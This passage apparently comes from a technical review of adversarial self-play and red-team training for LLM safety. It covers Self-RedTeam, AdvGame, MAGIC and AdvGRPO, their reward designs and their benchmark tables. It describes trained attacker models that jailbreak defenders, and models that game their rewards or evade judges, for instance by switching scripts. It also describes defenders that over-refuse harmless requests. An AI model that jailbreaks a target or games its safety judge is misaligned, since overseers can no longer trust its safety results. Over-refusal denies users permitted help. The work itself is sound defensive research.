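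Each patch in *Active Attacks* includes rehearsal, because it uses the successful attacks from every round. In *Lifelong Safety Alignment for Language Models*, Wang, Qin and colleagues (2025) went further. For each patch, they returned to the original model and trained it on their store of successful attacks, so the defender didn't have to retain earlier patches through later training. Retraining takes more compute as the store grows, and it protects only against earlier types of attack that the store still represents.

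Developers can easily test for forgetting if they keep the attacks from each round. *RvB* (2026) reports such a test over four rounds, in which later guardrails blocked old attacks better than earlier ones had. MART's falling rates on its two fixed test sets are weaker evidence against forgetting, because an average can improve even when one old attack starts working again.

Ordinary benign data helps the defender retain other abilities but does not preserve a patch. If the data contains many harmless stories, it could even weaken a patch against harmful ones. Each patch should therefore include both rehearsed attacks and benign examples, so that the defender has to learn to tell them apart.

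### When the defender refuses everything

A target model that refuses every request stops every attack, but it also ends the search because the attacker no longer receives rewards. Rehearsing old attacks makes this failure more likely if every rehearsed example ends in a refusal.

The patches in *Active Attacks* consist entirely of refusals. The patched Llama 3.2 3B resisted 100% of attacks from all six methods in the comparison, but a model that refused everything would get the same score. The researchers also tested the patched Qwen model on six general benchmarks, including school mathematics, and none of its scores fell by more than a point. Qwen is therefore unlikely to be refusing everything, but none of the benchmarks measures refusals of harmless questions that resemble attacks. A model trained to refuse the tetanus question may well refuse other medical questions.

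MART reduces this risk by excluding unhelpful answers from the defender's training data. In one published example, it excluded a flat refusal that scored 0.91 for safety but only 0.27 for helpfulness. Wang and colleagues instead added 20,000 ordinary conversations and XSTest, a public test of over-refusal, to the defender's training data. Because the defender trained on XSTest, its score on that test is no longer a fair measure of over-refusal.

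The most useful benign examples resemble the attacks. *ReSI* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) automates the search for a good patch in each round. One available training method uses harmless requests that look like attacks and rewards the defender only if its answer is both safe and fully compliant. Each patch can combine new attacks, replayed safety data and general tasks, and the search sets the proportions.

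A patched model replaces the old one only if it is safer and stays within limits on how much instruction-following it loses and how much it over-refuses. Both are measured against the original model. If they were measured against the previous round's model, a permitted loss of two points per round could add up to ten points over five rounds. Zheng and colleagues kept X-Teaming, a multi-turn attack, out of training, and its average success rate across four models fell from 86% to 31%.

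### When the attacker cycles between old tricks

Forgetting can make the attacker and target cycle through the same tricks. If the patch against claiming to be a teacher makes the story work again, the next attacker returns to the story, and the patch against that may make the teacher claim work again. Each round looks like progress because the latest trick stops working. Rehearsal breaks this cycle by keeping the reward for both tricks low. Benign data does not directly break it, but leaving that data out can start another cycle, in which a developer corrects over-refusal with a separate round of benign training that undoes the earlier patches.

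Wang and colleagues found that role-play and fictional scenarios fell from about 25% of successful strategies against the original defender to less than 5% after one patch, when technical abstraction and indirect questions became the most common. Wang and colleagues ran only two rounds, too few to see whether role-play would return.

Cycles can also arise without forgetting if the models are related as in rock-paper-scissors, so that each new defender beats the latest attacker but loses to an older one. To guard against this, Ma, Yang and colleagues (2023) kept populations of attackers and defenders in *Evolving Diverse Red-team Language Models in Multi-round Multi-agent Games* (the "rounds" in the title are turns of conversation). In each iteration, they trained a new attacker against a weighted mixture of all the defenders so far, and a new defender against a mixture of attackers. They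 then recalculated the weights so that neither side could gain much by changing its mixture.

Exploitability, the total amount that both sides could improve their scores by switching to their best replies, fell from 6.2 to about 0.8 after 15 iterations. A defender trained against a single fixed attacker was vulnerable to a different one. Its conversations had an average toxicity score of −9.65 with the attacker it trained against and +7.43 with one from the population method, where scores above zero mean harmful replies.

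Ma and colleagues infer cycles from the spread of scores between models, which first grew and then shrank, but models of unequal strength could produce the same pattern without any cycle. They also explicitly rewarded attackers for diversity, so the experiment does not show what a population achieves by itself. Scoring takes a lot of compute too, because 16 attackers and 16 defenders make 256 pairings. Rehearsing stored attacks takes much less, but the texts are fixed, so the defender doesn't see the new variations that a stored attacker could write.

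## One model in both roles or two separate models (Self-RedTeam and AdvGame)

When developers patch the defender in rounds, it stays fixed during each round, so the attacker can settle on one trick. Co-training updates the attacker and defender in the same run, so a trick can start to become less effective soon after the attacker finds it. The designer then has to choose between using one model for both roles and using a separate model for each.

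Training one model in both roles takes fewer computing resources than training two separate models. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) did this with a method called Self-RedTeam, described in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*. Self-RedTeam used no more memory than training a defender alone, but took 44–48% more time.

### How Self-RedTeam plays both sides

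Each game starts with a plain request from WildJailbreak, a public collection of harmful and harmless requests. Given instructions for the attacker role, the model disguises a harmful request or makes a harmless one look suspicious. The same model then answers the rewritten request, given instructions for the defender role. Before each move, it writes out its reasoning, which the other role never sees.

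A classifier called WildGuard labels the rewritten request as harmful or harmless. It also labels the reply as harmful or harmless, and as a refusal or an answer. The defender's reward has two parts:

- The defender gains a fixed amount if its reply is harmless and loses that amount if the reply is harmful.
- It gains a second amount for refusing a harmful request or answering a harmless one, and loses it for doing the opposite.

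The attacker receives the opposite of both parts, so the game is zero-sum. Separately from the zero-sum reward, the attacker receives a faithfulness bonus when the rewritten request gets the same label as the original, and both roles receive a bonus for keeping their reasoning separate from their answer.

Liu and colleagues found it critical to normalise the advantages separately for each role. Suppose a win earns a reward of +1 and a loss −1, and the defender wins seven games out of eight. The 16 rewards together have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so normalising them together gives each routine win by the defender an advantage of +1, the same as the attacker's only success. Normalising each role separately gives the defender's wins +0.38 each and the attacker's success +2.65, so the model learns most from the attack that worked and the reply that failed.

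### An argument for safety at equilibrium

Liu and colleagues support the method with a proof about where such a game could end. It has five premises:

1. An unsafe reply has a reward of −1, and a safe reply has a reward of at least 0.
2. The defender tries to raise this reward, and the attacker tries to lower it.
3. The attacker can send any prompt, and can send the same one every time.
4. The defender can always refuse, and a refusal counts as safe.
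5. The two sides have reached a Nash equilibrium, in which neither can do better by changing its strategy alone.

Suppose some prompt still gets an unsafe reply. The attacker could send only that prompt and keep the reward at −1. Its equilibrium strategy must do at least as well, so the reward at equilibrium is also −1. But the defender could then get at least 0 by refusing everything, which contradicts the fifth premise, so no such prompt can exist.

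The conclusion applies to every possible prompt, including those the attacker never wrote in training, so testing a finite set of attacks could not establish it.

The proof assumes that the defender gives one fixed reply to each prompt, but language models usually sample their replies. In *MAGIC*, Wen, He and colleagues (2026; a different team from RL-Hammer's) point out that the result then holds only on average. Suppose the defender answers a certain prompt safely nine times in ten, for a reward of 0.5, and unsafely otherwise, for a reward of −1, so that its average reward is 0.35. If the attacker already holds the defender's average reward below 0.35 with other prompts, it gains nothing by switching to this one, and the unsafe replies can persist at equilibrium.

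MAGIC uses a stricter condition, a subgame-perfect equilibrium, in which the defender gives the best possible reply to every prompt, not just those the attacker sends. Every reply the defender might give is then safe, but the proof assumes most of this conclusion, since a defender that always gives the best reply is safe almost by definition.

Real training falls short of the theorem's premises in several ways. Self-RedTeam stops after 200 updates, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem does not guarantee convergence. They are somewhat encouraged that the defender won nearly every game in training, but Bullwinkel and colleagues found that this also happens when the attacker is weak. PAIR, an outside attack in which a language model repeatedly refines a single prompt, still succeeded against the trained Qwen2.5-7B 18.5% of the time, down from 30.5% before training.

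"Safe" also means only that WildGuard rates a reply as safe, and the training rewards do not quite satisfy the first premise. If the two parts of the reward are equal in size, then for a request that WildGuard labels harmless, a harmful reply earns −1 + 1 = 0 and a refusal earns +1 − 1 = 0. The defender therefore has no incentive to refuse a harmful request disguised well enough to fool WildGuard. The attacker loses its faithfulness bonus for such a disguise, which discourages the tactic but does not prevent it.

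The attacker is also limited in which prompts it can send. It rewrites requests from a fixed collection, and the faithfulness bonus and a KL penalty keep it close to familiar text. Liu and colleagues describe the bonuses as constraints on which strategies each side may use, and argue that the proof applies unchanged. But the proof depends on an attacker that always sends one prompt and a defender that always refuses. The constraints exclude both, because the attacker must remain able to write harmless prompts and the defender must not refuse them. Repairing the proof would require a permitted defender that is safe on every prompt and still answers harmless ones, which is what the training is meant to produce.

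### Whether self-play kept the attacks varied

Liu and colleagues compared the self-play attacker with one trained against a fixed defender, using GPT-4o to sort both attackers' output into 35 known tactics. The attacker trained against a fixed defender used one tactic in 86.3% of its attacks. No single tactic appeared in more than 30% of the self-play attacker's attacks, which were also 17.8% more varied as measured by embedding similarity. The self-play attacker also kept the harmful or harmless intent of the original prompt more often than the other attacker, which did so in only about 60% of its rewrites.

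Tactic counts are better evidence of variety than the embedding measure, because RL-Hammer's attackers could satisfy that kind of measure with irrelevant text. However, both measures include failed attacks. As the defender improved, fewer self-play attacks succeeded, so some of the variety may come from attacks that no longer worked.

Updating the defender did not by itself keep the attacks varied. Without the hidden reasoning, self-play produced the least varied attacks of the methods compared. Planning a rewrite before writing it may help the attacker adapt to each request instead of reusing a formula.

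### Self-RedTeam's safety results

The full method adds ordinary conversations to the training data to preserve the model's general usefulness. The table shows results for Qwen2.5-14B, including attack success per prompt on three sets of disguised harmful requests. "Harmless requests answered" covers harmless requests written to look like jailbreaks, and AlpacaEval measures how often a judge model rates the model's answers above a stronger model's.

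| Training | WildJailbreak | HarmBench | DAN | Harmless requests answered | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.2% | 13.1% | 21.7% | 99.2% | 36.9% |
| Defender alone | 51.4% | 8.3% | 12.2% | 98.3% | 22.5% |
| Self-play | 27.2% | 4.6% | 4.0% | 95.5% | 21.0% |
| Self-play without hidden reasoning | 30.8% | 3.1% | 8.2% | 94.8% | 37.7% |
| Defender alone, with ordinary conversations | 50.5% | 8.4% | 10.4% | 98.8% | 35.5% |
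| Self-play, with ordinary conversations | 37.2% | 6.4% | 10.6% | 96.9% | 38.1% |

Self-play clearly helped when training did not include ordinary conversations. Adding them restored general usefulness but undid some of the safety gain. It also made the benefit of self-play smaller, and on DAN (the "Do Anything Now" jailbreaks) the benefit disappeared. For the 7B model, the defender trained alone with ordinary conversations did better than the full method on five of nine tests of harmful requests and worse on three.

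The loss of usefulness seems to come from the hidden reasoning, because self-play without it kept a high AlpacaEval score. But removing the reasoning is not a general solution, because Llama-3.1-8B trained without it answered only 53% of the harmless requests that look suspicious, compared with 94% under the full method.

The defender trained alone appears to have seen only the plain requests, with no attacker to disguise them, so these results support training on disguised requests but do not show that the attacker has to keep learning. The paper's headline reduction of up to 95% matches its result for plain harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B, where success fell from 6.3% to 0.3%.

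Two other groups later tested the released Qwen2.5-7B version. Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, used GPT-4o as the judge, and Wen and colleagues used a classifier called Qwen3Guard. Each cell gives attack success for the original model and then for the Self-RedTeam version:

| Disguised requests from | Liu and colleagues | Paulus and colleagues | Wen and colleagues |
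|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuardTest | 30.3% → 17.9% | 38.6% → 22.0% | 36.5% → 25.5% |
| WildJailbreak | 86.4% → 48.9% | 69.6% → 41.1% | 70.1% → 44.2% |
| HarmBench | 27.8% → 16.1% | 31.6% → 16.8% | 36.3% → 23.7% |
| DAN | 39.0% → 22.2% | 36.3% → 36.3% | 32.7% → 32.3% |

Most of the improvement held up, but neither group found a meaningful gain on DAN. The judges differ, and the groups may have prompted the model differently, so the original result is not necessarily wrong.

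### The case for two models

Paulus and colleagues argue that the attacker and defender need to be separate models, and their method, AdvGame, first released in December 2025, trains two. They have several objections to sharing weights. Opposite objectives update the same parameters, so learning in one role can interfere with the other. A model that learns to refuse harmful requests may also refuse to write them as the attacker, which leaves the defender without a serious opponent. They also argue that a model that will write harmful attacks when given the right instructions is unsafe to use as a defender.

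There is good evidence that a safety-trained model can refuse to attack. Paulus and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B would not write attacks, and Wen and colleagues also report a high refusal rate. This is easy to fix with two separate models. Paulus and colleagues used an "abliterated" Llama, edited to remove its refusals, as the attacker and the ordinary Llama as the defender.

With shared weights, the defender would have to start without its refusals too. Liu and colleagues tried this, and attack success on HarmBench fell from 65.4% to 22.1%. But the ordinary Llama ended with 14.4% attack success under the same method and answered more harmless requests. Separate models also let developers train one attacker against several defenders, as GPT-Red does.

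The evidence of interference between the roles is weaker. Separate normalisation is important in Self-RedTeam, which shows that opposite rewards need careful handling, but also that one model can learn from both. The instructions tell the model which role it is playing, so in principle it can learn different behaviour for each. Neither paper reports a direct test, which would keep the rewards, judge and amount of training the same and change only whether the roles share weights.

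AdvGame's closest variant to Self-RedTeam also uses numerical scores, but it has two models, a different reward and a larger judge. On Qwen2.5-7B, it lowered attack success on disguised WildJailbreak requests to 22.3%, compared with 41.1% for Self-RedTeam. But it did worse on HarmBench's plain requests, with 8.4% attack success compared with 3.8%. These mixed results do not establish whether sharing weights is harmful.

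### When the attacker's reward is the exact opposite

Another objection concerns the zero-sum reward. The homework helper, which may help a pupil plan an essay but must not write it, shows the problem. The attacker either disguises a request for an essay or makes an innocent planning request look like one. The payoffs are invented:

| Request | Reply | Defender, rewarded only for avoiding harm | Defender, also rewarded for usefulness | Attacker, exact opposite | Attacker, swapped goals |
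|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write the essay | Writes it | −1 | −1 | +1 | +1 |
| Write the essay | Declines | +1 | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| Write the essay | Gibberish | +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| Help plan it | Helps | +1 | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| Help plan it | Declines | +1 | −1 | +1 | +1 |
| Help plan it | Gibberish | +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 |

If the helper is rewarded only for avoiding harm, it can guarantee itself +1 by refusing everything. Adding a reward for usefulness lowers its reward when it refuses a planning request. The attacker can then also win by provoking a needless refusal, so the helper has to learn to tell harmful requests from harmless ones.

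But gibberish now counts as a failure by the helper, so an attacker with the exact opposite reward earns as much for confusing the helper as for getting the essay. If incoherent prompts are the easiest way to earn that reward, the attacker will learn to write them, and the helper will get little practice against pupils who want essays.

AdvGame avoids this by swapping the goals. The attacker's goal is for the defender to comply with harmful requests and avoid answering harmless ones. Gibberish achieves neither, so both sides lose and the game is no longer zero-sum.

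The objection applies better to a zero-sum version of AdvGame than to Self-RedTeam. WildGuard's labels cover harm and refusal but not quality. If WildGuard labels gibberish as a harmless answer, a gibberish reply to a harmless request is a full win for Self-RedTeam's defender, and the attacker gains nothing by provoking it. Paulus and colleagues do not report a version of AdvGame with exactly opposite rewards, so the size of the problem in practice is unknown.

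### Comparing replies instead of scoring them

In AdvGame, the attacker rewrites each request twice, and the defender answers each version twice. A judge model discards any rewrite that changes the meaning of the request, then compares two replies and picks the better one. For harmful requests, the defender should deflect by offering safe, related information instead of a flat refusal. The judge compares the attacker's two prompts using the defender's better reply to each, so the attacker trains against a slightly stronger opponent than the current defender.

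Each model learns from these choices through direct preference optimization (DPO), which minimises

L = −log σ( β · [ log π(w)/π₀(w) − log π(l)/π₀(l) ] )

Here w is the preferred output, l is the other one, π is the model in training, π₀ is the reference model, and σ is the function 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which maps any number to one between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the ratio of w's probability to l's rises above its value under the reference model. At the start, the bracket is 0 and the loss is about 0.69. With β at 0.1, as in AdvGame, a tenfold increase in the ratio lowers the loss only to about 0.58, so training still pushes strongly to increase it further.

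As in AutoInject, comparing attacks can help even when they all fail. If the defender deflects two prompts but reveals slightly more in reply to one, the attacker still learns which prompt was better.

AdvGame also generates its training examples from a running average of each model's recent parameters instead of the latest ones, so neither model has to adapt to every sudden change in the other. The table shows results for Qwen2.5-7B. ArenaHard tests usefulness on difficult user requests.

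| Version | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN | ArenaHard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 31.6% | 69.6% | 36.3% | 55.5 |
| Self-RedTeam | 16.8% | 41.1% | 36.3% | 52.2 |
| AdvGame | 4.7% | 8.5% | 10.3% | 61.3 |
| Attacker learns only the output format | 5.1% | 16.6% | 15.0% | 61.8 |
| Judge scores each reply separately | 14.1% | 30.8% | 20.7% | 56.3 |
| No running average | 19.9% | 49.5% | 25.0% | 60.6 |
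| GRPO with scores | 14.9% | 22.3% | 31.7% | 51.5 |

AdvGame was much safer than Self-RedTeam on these tests and more useful on ArenaHard, while its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, stayed at 71.8. It answered 94.4% of the harmless requests that looked suspicious, down from 100%. PAIR succeeded 7.2% of the time against AdvGame and 37.2% against Self-RedTeam. AdvGame had no advantage against GCG, which uses gradients to find nonsensical strings. GCG succeeded 25.3% of the time against AdvGame and 23.4% against Self-RedTeam, but AdvGame was designed to defend only against readable attacks.

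The two methods also had very different resources. AdvGame's training runs could use 16 processors for up to 48 hours, while Self-RedTeam used four of the same type for about two to four hours. AdvGame's judge for Qwen had 32 billion parameters, while WildGuard, Self-RedTeam's judge, has seven billion. These differences may explain some of AdvGame's advantage, regardless of the number of models or the form of the game.

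Within AdvGame, training the attacker mattered less than the comparisons or the running average. Freezing the attacker raised attack success on HarmBench by only 0.4 points, though it nearly doubled attack success on WildJailbreak. Paulus and colleagues suspect that separate scores are easier to exploit, because models trained on them got higher rewards in validation but did worse on the safety tests. They also found GRPO unstable but say better settings or rewards might help, and the cause is still in dispute.

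AdvGame's attacker is useful by itself. With ten attempts per goal, it achieved 55.6% of HarmBench's goals against the original Qwen model, compared with 45.0% for PAIR.

The trade-off is clearer in the Llama version. Attack success on HarmBench fell from 25.0% to 7.4%, but the model answered only 69.9% of the suspicious-looking harmless requests, down from 98.8%. Paulus and colleagues attribute this drop to a weaker attacker that wrote too few convincing examples of such requests. The model that Wang and colleagues had patched in rounds answered even fewer, just 11.2%, although it started from a slightly older Llama.

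### Training the judge, replaying failures and alternating updates

*TriPlay-RL* (2026) trains the judge along with the attacker and defender. This could correct systematic errors that a fixed judge would keep making throughout training. But something outside the game must correct the judge, or all three models could be trained toward the same wrong standard of harm.

*Be Your Own Red Teamer* replays past failures, which serves the same purpose in self-play as rehearsal does between rounds of patching.

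In MAGIC, Wen and colleagues train two separate models in turn, freezing one while the other learns. Before the game begins, the attacker learns from examples of 20 ways to rewrite a request, with reasoning supplied by Gemini 2.5 Pro. Wen and colleagues describe the framework as multi-turn, but each game in the published training algorithm has one attack and one reply. For longer conversations, they change only the attacker's instructions. X-Teaming reached 85.4% of its goals against Qwen2.5-7B trained with MAGIC, compared with 94.9% against the original model and 89.9% against Self-RedTeam.

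In MAGIC, the attacker's and defender's safety rewards are still exact opposites. Unlike in Self-RedTeam, whether the defender should refuse depends on the original request, so disguising the request cannot change the correct response. But MAGIC has no reward for staying faithful to the original request. If the attacker turns a harmless request into a harmful one, a refusal counts as a mistake. With equal rewards for harm and refusal, the defender gets 0 whether it refuses or gives a harmful answer, instead of the +2 it would get for answering the original request. The attacker therefore gains by changing the request, although its instructions prohibit this.

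MAGIC cut attack success against Qwen2.5-7B on WildGuardTest from 36.5% to 2.3%. The judge was Qwen3Guard, which had also supplied the training rewards. MAGIC's lead over Self-RedTeam was smaller when GPT-4o judged attacks on HarmBench. PAIR succeeded 25.3% of the time against MAGIC and 31.9% against Self-RedTeam.

Wen and colleagues also trained a defender against an attacker that stayed frozen after its initial training. Disguised WildJailbreak requests succeeded against this defender 12.7% of the time, compared with 19.8% for the full version, in which the attacker kept learning. But the defender trained against the frozen attacker answered only 81.2% of the harmless requests in XSTest, compared with 94.5% for the full version, and scored 23.5% on AlpacaEval, compared with 33.2%. A learning attacker therefore made the defender somewhat less safe in MAGIC but also less likely to refuse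 harmless requests, whereas in AdvGame it made the defender safer.

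## Alternating updates and separate reward channels (AdvGRPO, 2026)

In June 2026, Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft released AdvGRPO, which trains an attacker and a defender as separate models and, like MAGIC, freezes one while the other learns. They used GRPO, which Paulus and colleagues had found unstable in this setting, and ran a controlled test of how often to switch training between them.

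### Three stages of training

The first stage trains only the attacker, on single messages. The attackers were Qwen models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. The defender was GPT-4.1, because training against a fairly strong model produced attacks that transferred better. In the second stage, the attacker learns to hold conversations of up to three turns. It sees each reply before writing its next message, and the conversation ends early if the judge scores a reply above 0.9. Each turn has its own reward, so the attacker can learn which messages worked, but an early message that prepares a later success earns little. A separate score for the whole series of messages, which reflects how well they build on each other, partly makes up for this.

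The third stage co-trains the attacker with a Qwen2.5-7B defender. Starting with the attacker, each model learns for ten steps while the other stays fixed, and they alternate for up to 500 steps. Half of the defender's training goals are harmful and are turned into attacks by the attacker, while the other half are harmless requests that reach the defender unaltered. The published defenders trained only against single-message attackers, although conversational attackers were stronger.

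If both models start untrained, the defender soon dominates, leaving few GRPO groups with both successful and failed attacks to learn from. If each attack either succeeds or fails outright, 99% of groups of eight contain both outcomes when half of all attacks succeed, but only 15% do when one in 50 succeeds. The defender also has less to learn from, since it learns by comparing safe replies with unsafe ones. AdvGRPO therefore starts co-training with an attacker already trained in the first stage. That stage raised the 14-billion-parameter attacker's success rate against GPT-4.1 from 23% to 79% on unseen goals from AdvBench, a collection of harmful requests. The attacker's training goals also came from AdvBench.

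### Four rewards and two checks

GPT-4.1 also judges the training runs. It scores several qualities from 0 to 10, and a formula combines them into rewards between 0 and 1:

| Reward | Who receives it | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Harm elicited | The attacker (the defender receives 1 minus this reward) | relevance × (harm + detail) / 200 |
| Prompt quality | The attacker | faithfulness to the goal × (use of the assigned strategy + fluency) / 200 |
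| Reasoning | Attackers that reason before writing | commitment × (conciseness + faithfulness to the goal) / 200 |
| Helpfulness | The defender, on harmless requests | relevance × detail / 100 |

Because relevance multiplies the sum in the brackets, a reply must be relevant to score above zero, but it need not be harmful. A relevant, detailed reply with no harm in it could score 10 × (0 + 10) / 200, or 0.5. The defender would then lose half its reward, whereas it would lose none for an irrelevant flat refusal. The formula may therefore favour refusals over the safe, related information that AdvGame's judge prefers.

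The reasoning reward addresses a problem with Qwen3.5-9B, whose reasoning often ended in a refusal to do the attacker's task. The commitment score multiplies the other two scores, so such reasoning receives almost no reward. The reasoning reward was close to zero at first but rose after about ten steps.

Two simple checks override the judge. If an attack contains code blocks, headings or numbered lists, its prompt-quality reward becomes zero, because such formatting usually means the attacker has itself answered the harmful request. The defender gets zero if more than 30% of the letters in its reply to an English request are non-Latin. This stops it from evading the judge by switching to another script, though a reply in French would still pass.

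### How one reward can drown out another

The harm reward has a weight of 1 and the prompt-quality reward a weight of 0.5. Plain GRPO would add the weighted rewards together and normalise the total. AdvGRPO normalises each reward within the group before adding them. The difference shows in a group of four attacks with invented scores, where only attack A draws anything harmful from the defender but its prompt is poorly written:

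| Attack | Harm elicited | Prompt quality | Advantage if added first | Advantage if normalised first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 0.3 | −0.30 | +1.23 |
| B | 0 | 0.7 | +0.90 | −0.08 |
| C | 0 | 0.7 | +0.90 | −0.08 |
| D | 0 | 0.3 | −1.51 | −1.08 |

The prompt-quality scores vary more, so they dominate the total, and plain GRPO would discourage the only attack that made progress. Normalising each reward before adding them puts both on the same scale. Attack A then has +1.73 for harm and −1 for prompt quality, and its advantage is 1.73 − 0.5, or +1.23. AdvGRPO then rescales the advantages across the whole batch, which does not change their order.

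Liu, Dong and colleagues at NVIDIA (2026) introduced the technique in *GDPO* and tested it on tool use, mathematics and programming. They point out that adding rewards before normalising them also hides how many rewards an output has received. If one of two outputs receives nothing, plain GRPO gives the other the same advantage whether it receives one all-or-nothing reward or two. With separate normalisation, receiving both gives it twice the advantage of receiving one. *Decomposer* (2026), which trains a model to turn written music into programs, also warns that high-variance rewards can dominate when rewards are added before normalisation.

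Separate normalisation discards the size of the differences between rewards. If the judge had given attack A a harm reward of 0.005, the lowest possible score above zero, its advantage would still be +1.23. When every other attack in a group scores zero, a quirk of the judge can therefore count as much as real progress. Liu and colleagues found that when one reward is much easier to earn than another, models often concentrate on the easier one whatever its weight. They suggest giving the easier reward only when the harder one reaches a threshold. In AdvGRPO, that would remove the credit for well-written attacks that fail, and this credit is most useful early in training.

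Each of the defender's groups contains only one kind of reward, because a goal is either harmful or harmless. Normalising rewards separately therefore mainly affects the attacker, and any benefit to the defender's safety must come mostly from training against a better attacker.

### How well the attackers worked

The HarmBench classifier, which played no part in training, judged the final tests. These are the shares of HarmBench goals on which each attacker succeeded against GPT-4.1:

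| Attacker | Messages per goal | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1 | 29.0% | 69.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | up to 5 | 37.0% | 84.5% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 1 | 33.0% | 79.5% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | up to 5 | 60.0% | 91.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, with reasoning | 1 | 0.5% | 71.0% |

Conversations have an advantage partly because they give the attacker up to five chances to get a harmful reply. Removing a model's refusals did not work as well as training it to attack. A version of Qwen2.5-14B without refusals succeeded on 55.0% of goals in conversation, slightly fewer than the ordinary version.

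The attacks also worked on Phi-4-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B. Against these models, the 14-billion-parameter attacker achieved 61–69% of HarmBench goals with single messages and 82–89% with conversations. SEMA, an earlier method that writes every turn before seeing any replies, achieved 72–80% with the same base model. But SEMA did better on AdvBench against two of the three defenders. Both methods were trained on AdvBench goals, so Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest that adapting to replies helps with unfamiliar goals. All three defenders are small and none is recent, so the results provide little evidence about the strongest current models.

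### Comparing the defender with Self-RedTeam and AdvGame

Self-RedTeam (one model in both roles) and AdvGame (two models that learn from comparisons) had both produced defenders from Qwen2.5-7B. Bullwinkel and colleagues copied those defenders' results from AdvGame's paper instead of retesting them. Their paper and AdvGame's give different scores even for the original model, so this table includes both sets of scores for it. The first four columns of figures show attack success, where lower is better. The next two show the share of harmless requests that the model answered, first for requests that look like jailbreaks and then for those in XSTest.

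| Defender | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN | WildGuardTest | Jailbreak-like | XSTest | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, as tested for AdvGame | 31.6% | 69.6% | 36.3% | 38.6% | 100.0% | 82.4% | 71.8 |
| Self-RedTeam | 16.8% | 41.1% | 36.3% | 22.0% | 98.4% | 82.8% | 71.9 |
| AdvGame | 4.7% | 8.5% | 10.3% | 1.2% | 94.4% | 81.2% | 71.8 |
| Original, as tested for AdvGRPO | 18.8% | 85.9% | 39.3% | 23.7% | 99.2% | 95.6% | 73.5 |
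| AdvGRPO, 7B attacker | 8.1% | 31.7% | 25.7% | 2.0% | 95.6% | 95.6% | 73.4 |
| AdvGRPO, 14B attacker | 4.7% | 21.2% | 24.0% | 1.7% | 88.8% | 93.6% | 73.3 |

The judges may explain much of the disagreement. Paulus and colleagues used GPT-4o, while AdvGRPO used the classifier recommended for each benchmark. Comparing scores across the two sets is misleading whatever the cause. AdvGRPO appears to refuse far fewer XSTest requests than AdvGame, but AdvGame lost only 1.2 points from its own starting score, while AdvGRPO lost 2.0 with the larger attacker. Self-RedTeam's 16.8% on HarmBench also appears to be a small improvement over a starting score of 18.8%, but the matching starting score is 31.6%.

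AdvGame reduced attack success more than AdvGRPO did on all four safety tests, relative to each method's starting point. The gap was largest on DAN, where AdvGame achieved a 72% reduction and AdvGRPO 39%. AdvGame also used four times as many processors, of a newer type.

Training against the larger attacker produced a safer defender than training against the smaller one, but that defender answered fewer of the harmless requests that look like jailbreaks. This may be because it saw elaborate framings only around harmful goals during training. Self-RedTeam and AdvGame, by contrast, train their attackers to disguise harmless requests too. The evidence that attacker size matters is limited, however, because each AdvGRPO defender in the table comes from a single run.

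General ability hardly changed. Scores on MMLU, TruthfulQA and ARC-Challenge, which test knowledge and reasoning, moved by less than a point. On IFBench, which tests instruction following, the score of the defender trained against the smaller attacker fell from 31.3 to 29.7.

### The controlled test

To find out which parts of the method mattered, Bullwinkel and colleagues removed one at a time and trained each version three times, for 300 steps. The figures are average attack success rates with their standard deviations, except for XSTest, which again gives the share of harmless requests answered:

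| Version | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN | WildGuardTest | XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 4.9 ± 1.2 | 21.8 ± 5.4 | 22.9 ± 5.8 | 1.9 ± 0.6 | 95.6 ± 1.8 |
| Rewards added before normalising | 5.9 ± 5.0 | 30.4 ± 14.9 | 27.3 ± 4.3 | 2.1 ± 1.4 | 96.8 ± 2.1 |
| Switching every step | 6.0 ± 1.8 | 22.9 ± 6.6 | 28.2 ± 5.9 | 1.9 ± 0.5 | 96.3 ± 1.0 |
| Untrained attacker at the start | 7.1 ± 1.5 | 32.1 ± 16.9 | 29.4 ± 6.0 | 3.1 ± 2.2 | 96.9 ± 1.0 |

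None of these differences clearly exceeds the noise. With three independent runs per version, a difference must be about 2.8 times its standard error to pass the usual significance test. The effect of an untrained attacker on HarmBench comes closest, at 2.2 points with a standard error of about 1.1. The increases on WildJailbreak are larger, at 8.6 and 10.3 points, but each is only about one standard error.

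Removing a part raised average attack success in 11 of 12 comparisons and left it unchanged in the other. These comparisons are not independent evidence, because the four tests score the same trained models. Results on WildJailbreak varied about three times as much between runs when either separate normalisation or the attacker's head start was removed. Those two parts may make training more reliable, although three runs give only a rough estimate of the spread.

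Switching every step instead of every ten made little difference on most measures. Attack success rose by 1.1 points on HarmBench and WildJailbreak and did not change on WildGuardTest. It rose by 5.3 points on DAN, with a standard error of 4.8. The paper labels this version as lacking alternation, but it still updates one model at a time, so the test does not compare alternating with simultaneous updates. It also does not cover much longer intervals, such as the 1,000 attacker steps between patches in *Active Attacks*. The test's 300 steps may be too few for differences to appear, because in a longer run the two models' rewards kept fluctuating until about step 500.

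### Was GRPO the cause of AdvGame's instability?

When Paulus and colleagues trained AdvGame with GRPO, rewards fluctuated widely and the defender's performance on validation prompts declined. Attacks on the trained Llama defender succeeded only 1.7% of the time on HarmBench, but the defender answered only 45.6% of harmless requests that look like jailbreaks, down from 98.8%. Its score on ArenaHard, a test of usefulness, fell from 33.6 to 20.7. In AdvGRPO's controlled test, by contrast, helpfulness stayed high in all 12 runs.

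Several differences might explain this:

- AdvGame updated both models at every step, while AdvGRPO froze one of them.
- AdvGame's attacker started untrained.
- AdvGame's judge gave each reply a single overall score, while AdvGRPO's judge scored several qualities and normalised the resulting rewards separately.
- AdvGame's attacker also had to make harmless requests look suspicious, so both models had a harder task.
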